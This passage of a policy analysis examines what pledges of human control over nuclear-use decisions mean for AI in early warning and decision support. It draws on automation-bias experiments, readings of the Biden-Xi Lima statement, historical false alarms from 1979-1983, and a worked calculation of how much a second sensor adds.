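| Person | In the loop? | In control? | Involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who confirms every machine alert within seconds | Yes | Only if able to tell a false alert from a real one | Yes |
| Leader who cannot see how an assessment was reached | Yes | Of the order, but hardly of the grounds for it | Yes |
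| Supervisor with a veto and no time to use it | No, on the loop | No | Yes |

People outside the nuclear field have been in a position like the officer's. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call into Israeli targeting software in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that the person was male. The program reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases. By these accounts, a human authorized each bombing and so was in the loop every time.

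An officer who decides quickly may still be exercising control. An experienced officer with independent evidence can quickly reject an absurd alert, and a Soviet duty officer did disbelieve a satellite warning in 1983. What the officer does when the machine is wrong matters more than speed. One who would confirm a false alert as readily as a true one adds only a delay. Amoroso and colleagues point out that incentives encourage officers to go along with the machine, because an officer who wrongly overrides it takes the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software.

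A leader who cannot see how an assessment was reached still makes a real choice, but Erskine and Miller fear that leaders could be reduced to endorsing outputs they "can neither understand nor effectively audit". Presidents have always relied on other people's judgement, and none has understood the signal processing inside an early-warning satellite. But a president can ask the commander of NORAD why he or she is confident. If that confidence rests on an opaque machine-learning system, perhaps nobody in the chain can give the reason.

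A system's accuracy across thousands of trials does not establish whether a particular alert is right, and researchers who probe such systems have found errors that a human observer would not make. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) add in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that these systems are prone to fail in settings unlike those they were trained on. They distinguish predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which rests on well-understood physics and directly relevant data, from predicting what an enemy will do next, which involves uncertainty that no amount of data removes. A leader can reasonably accept the first kind of prediction without following the calculation, but would give away much more control by placing the same trust in a machine's estimate of enemy intentions.

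There may also be more than one loop, because Erskine and Miller expect the 18 organizations in the American intelligence community to build separate AI systems. A president could then receive several AI-assisted assessments that conflict, or one combined assessment that no longer shows the conflicts.

A supervisor's veto is useful only if the time between the alert and the irreversible act is longer than the supervisor needs to understand the alert and transmit an objection. Blair described a human version of this problem when he judged that an order countermanding a launch would almost certainly arrive too late. The difference between "in" and "on" the loop matters because, if time runs out before the person acts, the weapon is launched when that person is on the loop but not when they are in it. A person in the loop is still under pressure to act, since planners who fear losing the land-based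 missiles will not regard inaction as safe.

A common argument for AI in early warning is that faster processing would give leaders and crews more time. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it, because somebody must check a machine's output when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Faster processing helps only if it saves more time than the extra checking takes. If it saved two minutes but added three minutes of checking, for example, the leader would have one minute less. Whether their doubt is justified depends on how long the extra checking takes, and they give no figures for that. Software that displayed its evidence next to its conclusion might shorten the checking that crews already do, while an opaque system would more likely lengthen it or tempt crews to skip it.

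### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists have studied it mostly in aviation and other fields where decisions are urgent.

A person in the loop can miss a computer's errors even when the evidence needed to catch them is in view. In a much-cited 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

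Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested a national-security task on a much larger scale, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft, received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected how much participants relied on the AI. The result suggests that a short introductory course for duty officers could increase automation bias, although the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

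There is less evidence from people closer to nuclear decisions. Erskine and Miller describe a 2025 study by Lushenko as the first experiment on how an AI system's features affect whether American military personnel who might use it in strategic deliberations trust it. Trust is related to automation bias but doesn't measure it, since an officer who trusts the system may still check its output.

The newest exercise, reported in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), did simulate a nuclear crisis. Military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and policy specialists worked through the same scenario three times. In the first round they had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and discussion with each other. The organizers then added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. In the last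 round the disruption continued, but software also flagged points where bias might enter, without recommending any decision.

The participants embraced the AI's output when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not. One said that the AI "gave us confidence", while others complained that they did not know what it was optimizing for. Confident speakers often shaped the outcome more than the data did. Pogrebna and Paul present these as qualitative observations. Every group went through the rounds in the same order, so the design cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of practice.

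Selective trust is in some ways a more worrying failure than automation bias. An officer who always defers to the machine will at least accept a reassuring output as well as an alarming one, but a group that already expects an attack may believe the machine when it reports missiles and discount it when it reports none. In both cases a human is in the loop and involved, yet the human and the machine do little to correct each other.

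The experiments show that people with access to better evidence often fail to use it, and that design and training affect how often this happens. But they do not establish how often a NORAD crew, which trains constantly and compares two kinds of sensor, would confirm a false alarm.

### Extending "meaningful human control" to advice

The campaign group Article 36 developed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for autonomous weapons, out of concern that a human could be present only as a formality. The group focused on whether the person who presses the button can judge the information that leads to pressing it.

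Amoroso and colleagues propose applying the idea to decision-support systems, whose advice a person may accept, revise or reject. They argue that these systems can raise a problem of control even though a human always decides. In weapon operations, they assign people three roles: to catch failures of the machine, to bear accountability, and to act as moral agents. A person who signs off on outputs without being able to check them cannot perform the first role, which is the most important when a machine gives advice.

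For the details they adapt a 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross on autonomous weapons, which asked that people be able to judge whether a weapon will attack only legitimate targets, and to intervene if needed. In the version for decision support, the people who decide must be in a position to do four things:

- assess whether what the system claims to perceive is true;
- form considered and well-informed judgements about its recommendations;
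- evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them;
- filter the information and advice it supplies.

To make this possible, Amoroso and colleagues recommend interfaces that suit human cognitive limits, including features that slow high-stakes decisions or warn of over-reliance. They also want a clear division of responsibility among everyone from designers to commanders, and training that teaches scepticism as well as procedure. They would prefer a binding treaty, but failing that, states could write the requirements into national doctrine and military manuals.

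This is much more exact than any of the pledges. An outsider with access could test whether a crew can detect a planted false alert, or whether an adviser can explain a recommendation. Of the people in the table, the officer would pass only if able to recognize a false alert, the leader would pass only if someone in the chain could explain the assessment, and the supervisor would fail.

The proposal also has weaknesses. It sets no threshold for how well a person must be able to assess a claim or how much time is enough. Its main example applies only partly to nuclear warning, because the Israeli staff reportedly faced a stream of targets and pressure to produce more, while a nuclear warning centre has no quota and far fewer serious alerts. Time is short in both settings, but a system that slows down a decision is hard to reconcile with launch under attack, when a president has less than ten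 minutes. To meet the requirement, a state might have to keep opaque AI out of the warning process or give up the option of launching before impact, and Amoroso and colleagues do not say which.

### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In December 2024, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, according to the Arms Control Association. It also rejected the technical standards of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It argued that none of these terms has a clear definition in international law. Russia held that the human who decides to use force bears the responsibility, and it wanted to leave open the means of exercising control.

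The objection describes these terms accurately, and if a treaty relied on them, each party could easily declare itself compliant. The replies to the objection come from the wider debate about military AI rather than from a direct exchange with Russia.

One approach is to replace the contested word "meaningful" with a list of abilities. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, summarized by Su and colleagues, drew such a list from states' views. Operators should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law. They should be able to exercise judgement, to limit the tasks, targets, duration, area and scale of use, to change the mission, and to interrupt or deactivate the system. Lawyers and engineers can debate each item without first agreeing on what "meaningful" means. However, the list was written for conventional weapons, and the ability to deactivate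 a system is of no use once a ballistic missile has been launched.

The American and British governments argue that the definition of the human role should stay open-ended, because the proper role depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. This is a fair defence of a national standard that officials can apply case by case, but it is less convincing for an international promise, since other governments cannot see how those officials apply it.

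A third answer is that definitions can come later. Just Security notes that international bodies had to work out the boundaries of chemical and biological weapons and the meaning of "use of force", and that some of those disagreements continue. Amoroso and colleagues argue that existing law can already be read as requiring meaningful human control. On that view, the term names duties that states already have, such as taking precautions before an attack. Russia could answer that this reading is disputed.

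Su and colleagues note that some observers suspect Russia's real motive is to keep its freedom to seek a military advantage. They may be right, but the terms would still be unclear. A better reply to Russia's objection is that its own 2026 nuclear pledge relies on "involvement" and "judgment", which also lack settled legal meanings. By the standard it set in 2024, Russia would have to object to putting that pledge into a treaty.

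## What counts as "the decision to use nuclear weapons"

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, they affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The word "decision" can mean the moment when someone chooses or all the deliberation leading up to it.

The Lima sentence can be read narrowly, as covering only authorization (giving the order), or widely, as also covering the warning, assessment, options and advice that lead to the order. Suppose software detected an attack, judged it real and drafted the only option the president saw, and the president then approved it. The American government would have kept its word on the narrow reading, but on the wide reading that would depend on whether people had also controlled the earlier steps.

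Specialists often use the related term "nuclear decision making" broadly. In a workshop report, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) applied it to everything from launch authority to decision support and real-time analysis of events. Su and colleagues found that governments, too, often look beyond the decision itself to the events that could lead to it. But the Lima sentence refers to "the decision", not "decision making", so this broad usage is weak evidence of what the sentence means.

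### The case for the narrow reading

The other pledges provide the best evidence for the narrow reading. The 2022 American, British and French paper covers actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions. If a decision already included informing it, the word "informing" would add nothing. SIPRI (2025) highlights a separate point in the same paper about a "deliberate process" that gives leaders enough time to gather information and consider courses of action. The three governments thus distinguished the process from the decision.

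Writing about presidential authority, former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn also distinguish the "final decision", which belongs to the president alone, from the advice that should "inform that decision" (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on Nuclear Use Authority*).

The argument also depends on Biden and Xi having left out "informing" deliberately. American officials certainly knew the longer wording, and China had not endorsed the 2024 REAIM blueprint, which contains it. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan, Biden's adviser, whether China's position had changed since then. He replied only that the two sides had not had this agreement a year earlier and had it now. The omission looks deliberate, although China may have had other objections to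 the blueprint, and summit summaries are usually brief.

Two former American officials have since described the promise in narrow terms. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview, Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on Biden's National Security Council, called it "much simpler, less expansive" than the American pledge. Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject at the White House, said the red line was the decision to employ nuclear weapons. McGuire called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because AI would greatly improve early warning. Their accounts are good evidence of what Washington meant, but not of what Beijing meant. McGuire's point about early warning is also consistent with the wide reading, which would allow AI into the process as long as people controlled it.

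Six months before Lima, a US official had described Washington's aim more broadly. OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024) summarizes a briefing by Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official. Dean asked China and Russia to match American declarations that AI would never make decisions on nuclear weapons, which fits the narrow reading. But he also described the American commitment as complete human control over the "handling" of the weapons.

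### The argument from purpose

The wide reading rests mainly on what the promise is for. The argument has three premises:

1. The promise is meant to prevent nuclear use by mistake.
2. Such mistakes often begin before the leader gives an order.
3. Where a promise is ambiguous, the reading that serves its purpose is the right one.

The claim about purpose is well supported. Sullivan presented the promise as a step in nuclear risk reduction, which he defined as practices "around trying to avoid mistake and miscalculation". In the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), China and the United States, along with Russia, France and Britain, had already pledged to strengthen their measures against "unauthorized or unintended use".

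But Sullivan also gave a more modest purpose. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in these fields. A narrow promise would be enough to serve that purpose.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that stopping AI from taking independent control of the weapons does little to prevent unintended launches. They argue convincingly that a mistake could begin before the launch decision, when a system invents data about a threat. Backup systems might correct the data, or operators might check it against the original source. If both safeguards failed, the false data would become the basis for a recommended strike, and a leader who accepted the recommendation would be making a human decision based on that data.

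Inferring the pledge's meaning from its purpose is harder to defend, because governments often make limited commitments towards a large goal, so the goal does not show how much they have committed to. Saltini and Pan themselves do not read the Lima sentence as covering the earlier steps. They consider it inadequate and want the two governments to add measurable safety targets.

Sullivan's best-known remark also fits the narrow reading better. Asked what the agreement would involve, he replied that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", and that a good place to start was the "straightforward proposition" that humans should control the decision. A proposition that covered every sensor report and briefing would hardly be straightforward, though the leaders could have accepted a broad principle and left the details for later.

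A more plausible argument for wide coverage relies on the word "control" rather than a broad reading of "decision". If control requires understanding and a real ability to choose otherwise, a leader who is badly mistaken about events has less control over the order itself. The Lima sentence would then indirectly cover any earlier step that left the leader without a real choice. It might rule out software that offered a single option and no way to question it, though it would not require a person to approve every warning. However, neither government has endorsed such a demanding idea of control.

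### The readouts in two languages

The US and Chinese governments each published their own summary, or readout, of the meeting between Biden and Xi, rather than a joint text signed by both leaders. Vaddi considered it a success that the same sentence appeared in both readouts. In English, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese readout in the Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024) both contain the key words "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

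The Chinese-language text is less clear. In the report by Han and Yang for Xinhua, China's state news agency, the clause is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The grammar allows two readings:

- The two sides should maintain human control of the decision on using nuclear weapons.
- The two sides should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons.

In the second reading, the "decision" is an existing policy and humans control "use", which could include carrying out an order as well as giving it. The first reading is much safer to adopt because China's own English translation follows it. Neither reading explicitly includes warning, assessment or advice.

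Chinese also has no articles and usually does not mark plurals, so the clause could mean "decisions" as easily as "the decision". The English singular is therefore weak evidence for the narrow reading. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English item on the Chinese government's website, is more helpful. It describes "human control, instead of AI, over the decision", which presents the issue as whether a human or a machine decides.

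According to the American readout, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That sentence could apply to AI in warning systems, but it does not require human control. The comparison in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* shows that the Chinese readout has no similar sentence about military AI.

### Alerts, dispersal and recall

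Before using nuclear weapons, governments can send mobile missiles out of their bases, move bombers to other airfields or order submarines to sea. On the narrow reading, software could start all of these moves without breaking the pledge, because none of them is a decision to use a nuclear weapon.

The wide reading covers these moves only if they belong to the process that produces the decision. In one sense they come after the decision, since they prepare forces to carry out an order, but they also shape it, because an adversary who sees missiles leaving their bases may respond in kind, leaving both leaders less time to decide. Official practice supports including them. The Pentagon's description of nuclear decision-making covers moving weapons as well as using them. In India, according to Su and colleagues, the cabinet committee on security has reviewed the state of readiness and the procedures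 for each stage of alert and launch. India's broader pledge fits alerts better than the Lima sentence does.

An order to stop is not naturally a decision to use, but bombers are a harder case because their crews can still turn back. One could argue that the decision to use a weapon remains open until the crew releases it, and that human control must include the power to reverse that decision. On that view, a system that blocked a president's recall order would break the promise even on the narrow reading. A system that turned the bombers back by itself would also override a human, but it would prevent the use of a weapon.

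The promise is less clear about a nuclear war that has already begun. McGuire insisted that a human must make the initial decision but thought that, once nuclear weapons had been launched, AI might make many others, "potentially even including employment decisions". This is narrower than the narrow reading, because it limits "the decision" to the first one. Nothing in the Lima sentence supports that limit, since ordering a second strike an hour later is also a decision to use nuclear weapons. But if the first order set off a series of strikes that would continue until somebody intervened, the sentence would not clearly require that a human be able to stop them. The American pledge addresses this directly by covering decisions to "initiate and terminate" use.

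### A warning that never arrives

Suppose software that screens satellite data dismisses a real attack as noise, and no one tells the president. The president makes no decision because there seems to be nothing to decide. On the narrow reading, the government has kept its promise, since no machine has decided to use a nuclear weapon.

The wide reading does not clearly cover this case either. It covers the process leading to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and here the process has led to no such decision. The case would be covered only if "the decision to use" meant the decision whether to use, including the choice to do nothing. That meaning fits the Chinese wording, "the decision on using nuclear weapons", somewhat better than the English.

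Even on the wide reading, the promise could not require every signal to reach the president, since officers already screen out many false alarms. But it could require that a person, and not only a program, be responsible for dismissing a signal of a possible attack. Crews might, for example, check a sample of the rejected signals or approve the rules for rejecting them.

A government that relied on launch under attack would lose that option if it missed the warning. One that planned to absorb the attack first could still decide afterwards whether to retaliate, if its leaders and communications survived. Su and colleagues report that fear of missing a fast or stealthy attack may drive governments to automate more of their warning systems.

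### A weapon that steers itself

Computers guide every ballistic missile, so a nuclear-armed drone that steered itself after a human ordered its launch would not raise a new problem, but one that chose its own target would. Vaddi imagined a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and strike their targets without separate approval for each attack. Vaddi added that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today.

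On the narrow reading, the president's approval satisfies the promise. The wide reading gives the same result because it adds only steps before the order. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* goes further in a photo caption, which says Biden and Xi agree that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of launches, although their sentence does not mention execution.

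One objection applies on either reading, which is that a decision to use a nuclear weapon normally includes choosing its target. If a president ordered an attack on a known base and the drone chose only its route, a human would have made the whole decision. But if the order were to destroy whatever missile launchers the drone could find, software would make part of the decision by choosing the targets.

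McGuire would accept a separate ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, which suggests he does not think the existing promise covers them. He mentioned American worries about accidents with Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed underwater vehicle. The policy Congress adopted in December 2024 comes closer to covering such weapons, because it calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Vaddi took this to mean a regional commander with delegated authority would also have to be in the loop.

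### Britain's "political control" and China's "ultimate responsibility"

Britain's promise of "human political control of our nuclear weapons" "at all times" applies to the weapons, so it does not depend on what counts as a decision. Read naturally, it covers alerts and dispersal, and would rule out a nuclear drone that chose its own targets. But if political control means only the prime minister's exclusive power to authorize use, the promise covers little more than the narrow reading of the Lima sentence. "At all times" cannot be entirely literal, because Britain's nuclear weapons are carried on ballistic missiles, which no politician controls after launch. Suppressing a warning would not break the promise, because the weapons would remain under political control even though the prime minister did not know there was a decision to make.

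The Chinese wording of an earlier document suggests that China's "ultimate responsibility" makes humans accountable without guaranteeing them the final say. *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a Chinese submission to the United Nations on military AI, calls humans the 最终责任主体, the party that finally bears responsibility. Since responsibility does not require control, the phrase does not settle the cases of the missed warning and the automatic alert.

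The other half of China's 2025 statement, on keeping "relevant weapons systems" under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", covers more. If nuclear forces are among the relevant systems, it would forbid software from dispersing missiles without authorization. It would probably not cover a warning satellite, which is not a weapon, or an action that a leader had authorized in advance. Its effect on a self-steering drone is uncertain, partly because China defines autonomous weapons unusually narrowly. According to Breaking Defense, China counts only systems that no human oversees after release, so a drone that still reported to an operator might not count as autonomous, even if it picked its own target.

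## Early warning and attack assessment

The 2022 joint paper and that year's American Nuclear Posture Review both promise a human role in "all actions critical to informing" decisions about nuclear weapons. A leader who faces a possible missile attack knows little about it beyond the data from satellites, radars and computers, so these machines inform the decision. Whether the promise covers them depends on what they do before a person looks at the result, and on which of their actions are "critical".

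### From a sensor hit to a level of confidence

Much of the public detail about American warning procedure comes from an instruction that STRATCOM issued in 2011 and later released with parts blacked out. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that newer procedures may have replaced the instruction but considers its basic design still relevant.

STRATCOM divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out an event, such as a missile launch, from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare or radio interference. Discrimination means working out from the event's location and direction whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centers, by voice or from computer to computer. A lower detection threshold catches fainter launches and also produces more false reports. Planners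 can adjust this balance, but according to the instruction the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, explains that the early-warning satellite system compares each heat source with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce similar signatures.

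The United States checks satellite warnings against radar, a practice specialists call dual phenomenology. Sunlight might cause a false alarm from a satellite that detects heat, but it should not cause one from a radar that tracks solid objects. Neither can identify what a missile carries. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that warning of a missile differs from detecting a nuclear explosion, for which the United States has separate sensors in space.

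Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert goes out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. That was not true in 1980, when a faulty display sent bomber crews to their aircraft even though no sensor had detected a threat. In Hart and Goldwater's account, the satellites started the process on their own, and radar data followed minutes later. Confirmation affected how much confidence officers placed in a warning, but an alert could begin without it. The rules may have tightened since.

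In 1980 there were three levels of conference for assessing a warning, and who took part depended on confidence that the threat was real. Duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference to evaluate sensor data. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. For the first half of 1980, they counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Only four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, and the military had never held a missile attack conference.

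Today, the president and advisers confer when a warning reaches "medium or high confidence", according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). The military has also distinguished between two kinds of confidence. In March 1980, during a test at a radar site not yet in service, the system mistook a simulated target for a real one. *False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) records separate assessments of "system confidence" and "NORAD confidence" in that case. The first presumably concerned the equipment, and the second NORAD's own view of whether an attack was under way.

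### Steps that already happen without a person

Several of these steps need no human approval. Under the 2011 instruction, a "sensor system and or operator" may release a notification when a signal resembles a missile launch, so a person need not take part. Saltini and colleagues describe a system that automatically classifies and escalates initial alerts once the data pass preset thresholds. The communications equipment sends each report over both a fast path and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software automatically deletes the second copy when it arrives.

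Read literally, the loop wording would require a person to approve each of these steps, at least if they are critical to what the president learns. The United States would then have been in breach of its promise from the day it made it. Probably no government meant this. The joint paper describes its own version as "consistent with long-standing policy", and automatic detection had been part of that policy for decades.

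A looser reading would require only that people evaluate the data before anyone acts on them. This matches how officials have long described the system. Hart and Goldwater wrote that trained personnel judged the data at every step and that only they could direct any action. But such a promise would add little to what the United States already does, and the government could keep it even if a single opaque program gave the commander of NORAD one line of text to assess. The physicist Richard Garwin, quoted in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019), thought that even the existing system left the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

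The control-and-involvement wording is no easier to apply. People have some control over every automatic detection because they set the thresholds in advance, but nobody is involved when a particular detection happens. The American warning system also supplies a British space operations center, so the United States partly determines whether people control the machines that inform a British decision.

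The instruction does put a person in the loop in the separate system that warns of shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad. In peacetime, an operator must take two actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one, which keeps a person in the loop but weakens the safeguard against accidental release when a mistake would be most dangerous. The rules also favour sending the report. An operator who fails to release a qualifying event has committed a "mission failure", whereas one who releases a false report must send a cancellation. STRATCOM accepts more false reports in this system because the missiles arrive so quickly. For warning of an attack on North America, it demands "unambiguous" information, a standard that Hayes thinks no real system can meet.

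### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 had different causes. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system mistakenly reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call about it at four in the morning. Odom later told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

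On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, in the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, recounting what Brzezinski told him. Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

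The attack on the display came from software, not from the sensors. The software simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers, and it "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display", according to the National Security Archive. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* still says so, but the Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, the Air Force had accepted the computer system two months before the false alarm despite known deficiencies. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that the military called off the alert because people checked the radars and satellites themselves and neither showed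 an attack.

In March 1980, a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of its training. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the computed area of possible impact for one missile included "Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon". The warning system had correctly detected real missiles, but the projected threat was wrong.

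The fourth case began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, reports that the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles ten minutes later, and then 220 that had supposedly landed. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, showed nothing.

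The officers did not believe the warning because the displays fed directly by the sensors were empty, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The procedure continued even after they had reached this conclusion. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

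Three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, it happened again and the crews started their engines once more. A program installed after the first alarm to catch a repetition failed to catch it. Investigators traced the errors to a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending. Brown also told Carter that engineers could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

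NORAD then changed the message format, added automatic error checks and installed the missing screen. SAC's duty officers had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but in most conditions they now had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data first. The repairs cost over $16 million. GAO reported in 1985 that the false events were still occurring.

Observers disagree about how dangerous these episodes were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, since starting a bomber's engines is many steps away from an attack. GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible, because a premature alert can be a serious problem even if it is not a launch. Brown trusted what he called "human safeguards". The political scientist Scott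 Sagan objected that officials might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Hart and Goldwater also worried about whether the same crews could have recognized a real attack amid spurious data.

The human safeguard worked in November and June because officers could check the sensor data directly, without relying on the faulty component. The radars and satellites were independent of each other, but that would have helped little if officers could have seen their data only through the same failing computer.

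### The Soviet alarm of 1983

In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported American land-based missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Su and colleagues attribute the alarm to a malfunction of this partly automated system. The usual explanation is that its satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as false, although he later recalled that the satellites had given it "the highest degree of certainty". He weighed that certainty against what he called a funny feeling in his gut, his fear of being responsible for a third world war, and the small number of missiles. The system showed five, and "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

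Petrov was more than a formality, because he could contradict the warning system and did. In Sankaran's account, he relied on instinct and on background knowledge about how a war would begin. His reasoning about the number of missiles was sound in 1983, when the Soviet Union expected any American first strike to be enormous. His fear of starting a war was a less reliable guide, because it would have given him just as much reason to reject a true warning.

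### What a second sensor adds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on independent evidence. Suppose a real attack happens on one day in a million. A sensor detects 99.9% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. If *p* is the daily probability of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

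*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With these numbers, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack is 0.000000999 divided by about 0.000101, or roughly 1%. In a million days, about 2,700 years, the sensor would report the one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. The high detection rate makes little difference because real attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

With a second sensor of the same quality, a state could respond only when both raise the alarm. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both is then right about 99% of the time. Requiring both alarms also raises the share of attacks missed from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

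The gain from using a second sensor disappears if the data from both sensors pass through one program whose errors affect both readings.

| Arrangement | False alarm on one day in | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two sensors with unrelated errors | 100 million | About 99% |
| Two sensors, with 1% of each one's false alarms from a shared cause | About 1 million | About 50% |
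| Two sensors, one shared classifier that makes both errors | 10,000 | About 1% |

The third row is perhaps the most worrying. If only one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, the figure falls from 99% to about 50%. Real sensors share power supplies, communication lines, software and assumptions about what an enemy missile looks like, so their errors are unlikely to be completely independent.

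The figures do not depend on who authorizes the response. If a president approves a strike whenever the shared classifier reports an attack, about 99 of every 100 such strikes will respond to a false alarm. A person can reduce that share only by adding information the classifier has not already used. The officers of 1980 did this by checking the sensor displays, and Petrov did it by considering how a war would start.

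The political situation is one such piece of information, and analysts are right to weigh it. If the chance of an attack on a given day rose to 1 in 1,000 during a severe crisis, a single sensor's alarm would be right about 91% of the time. But the calculation also shows that officers who greatly overestimated the danger would believe a false alarm that they ought to doubt.

### Who decides what is "critical"

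None of the pledges defines "critical", so each government interprets its own promise. In the United States, the offices that design the warning system would presumably decide in practice which steps are critical. The 2011 instruction gives one of them, the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office, "strict control of the architectures and operational procedures", which it exercises through review boards. When an engineer proposes to automate a step and a board approves the proposal, they may in effect decide whether the step is critical without discussing the pledge.

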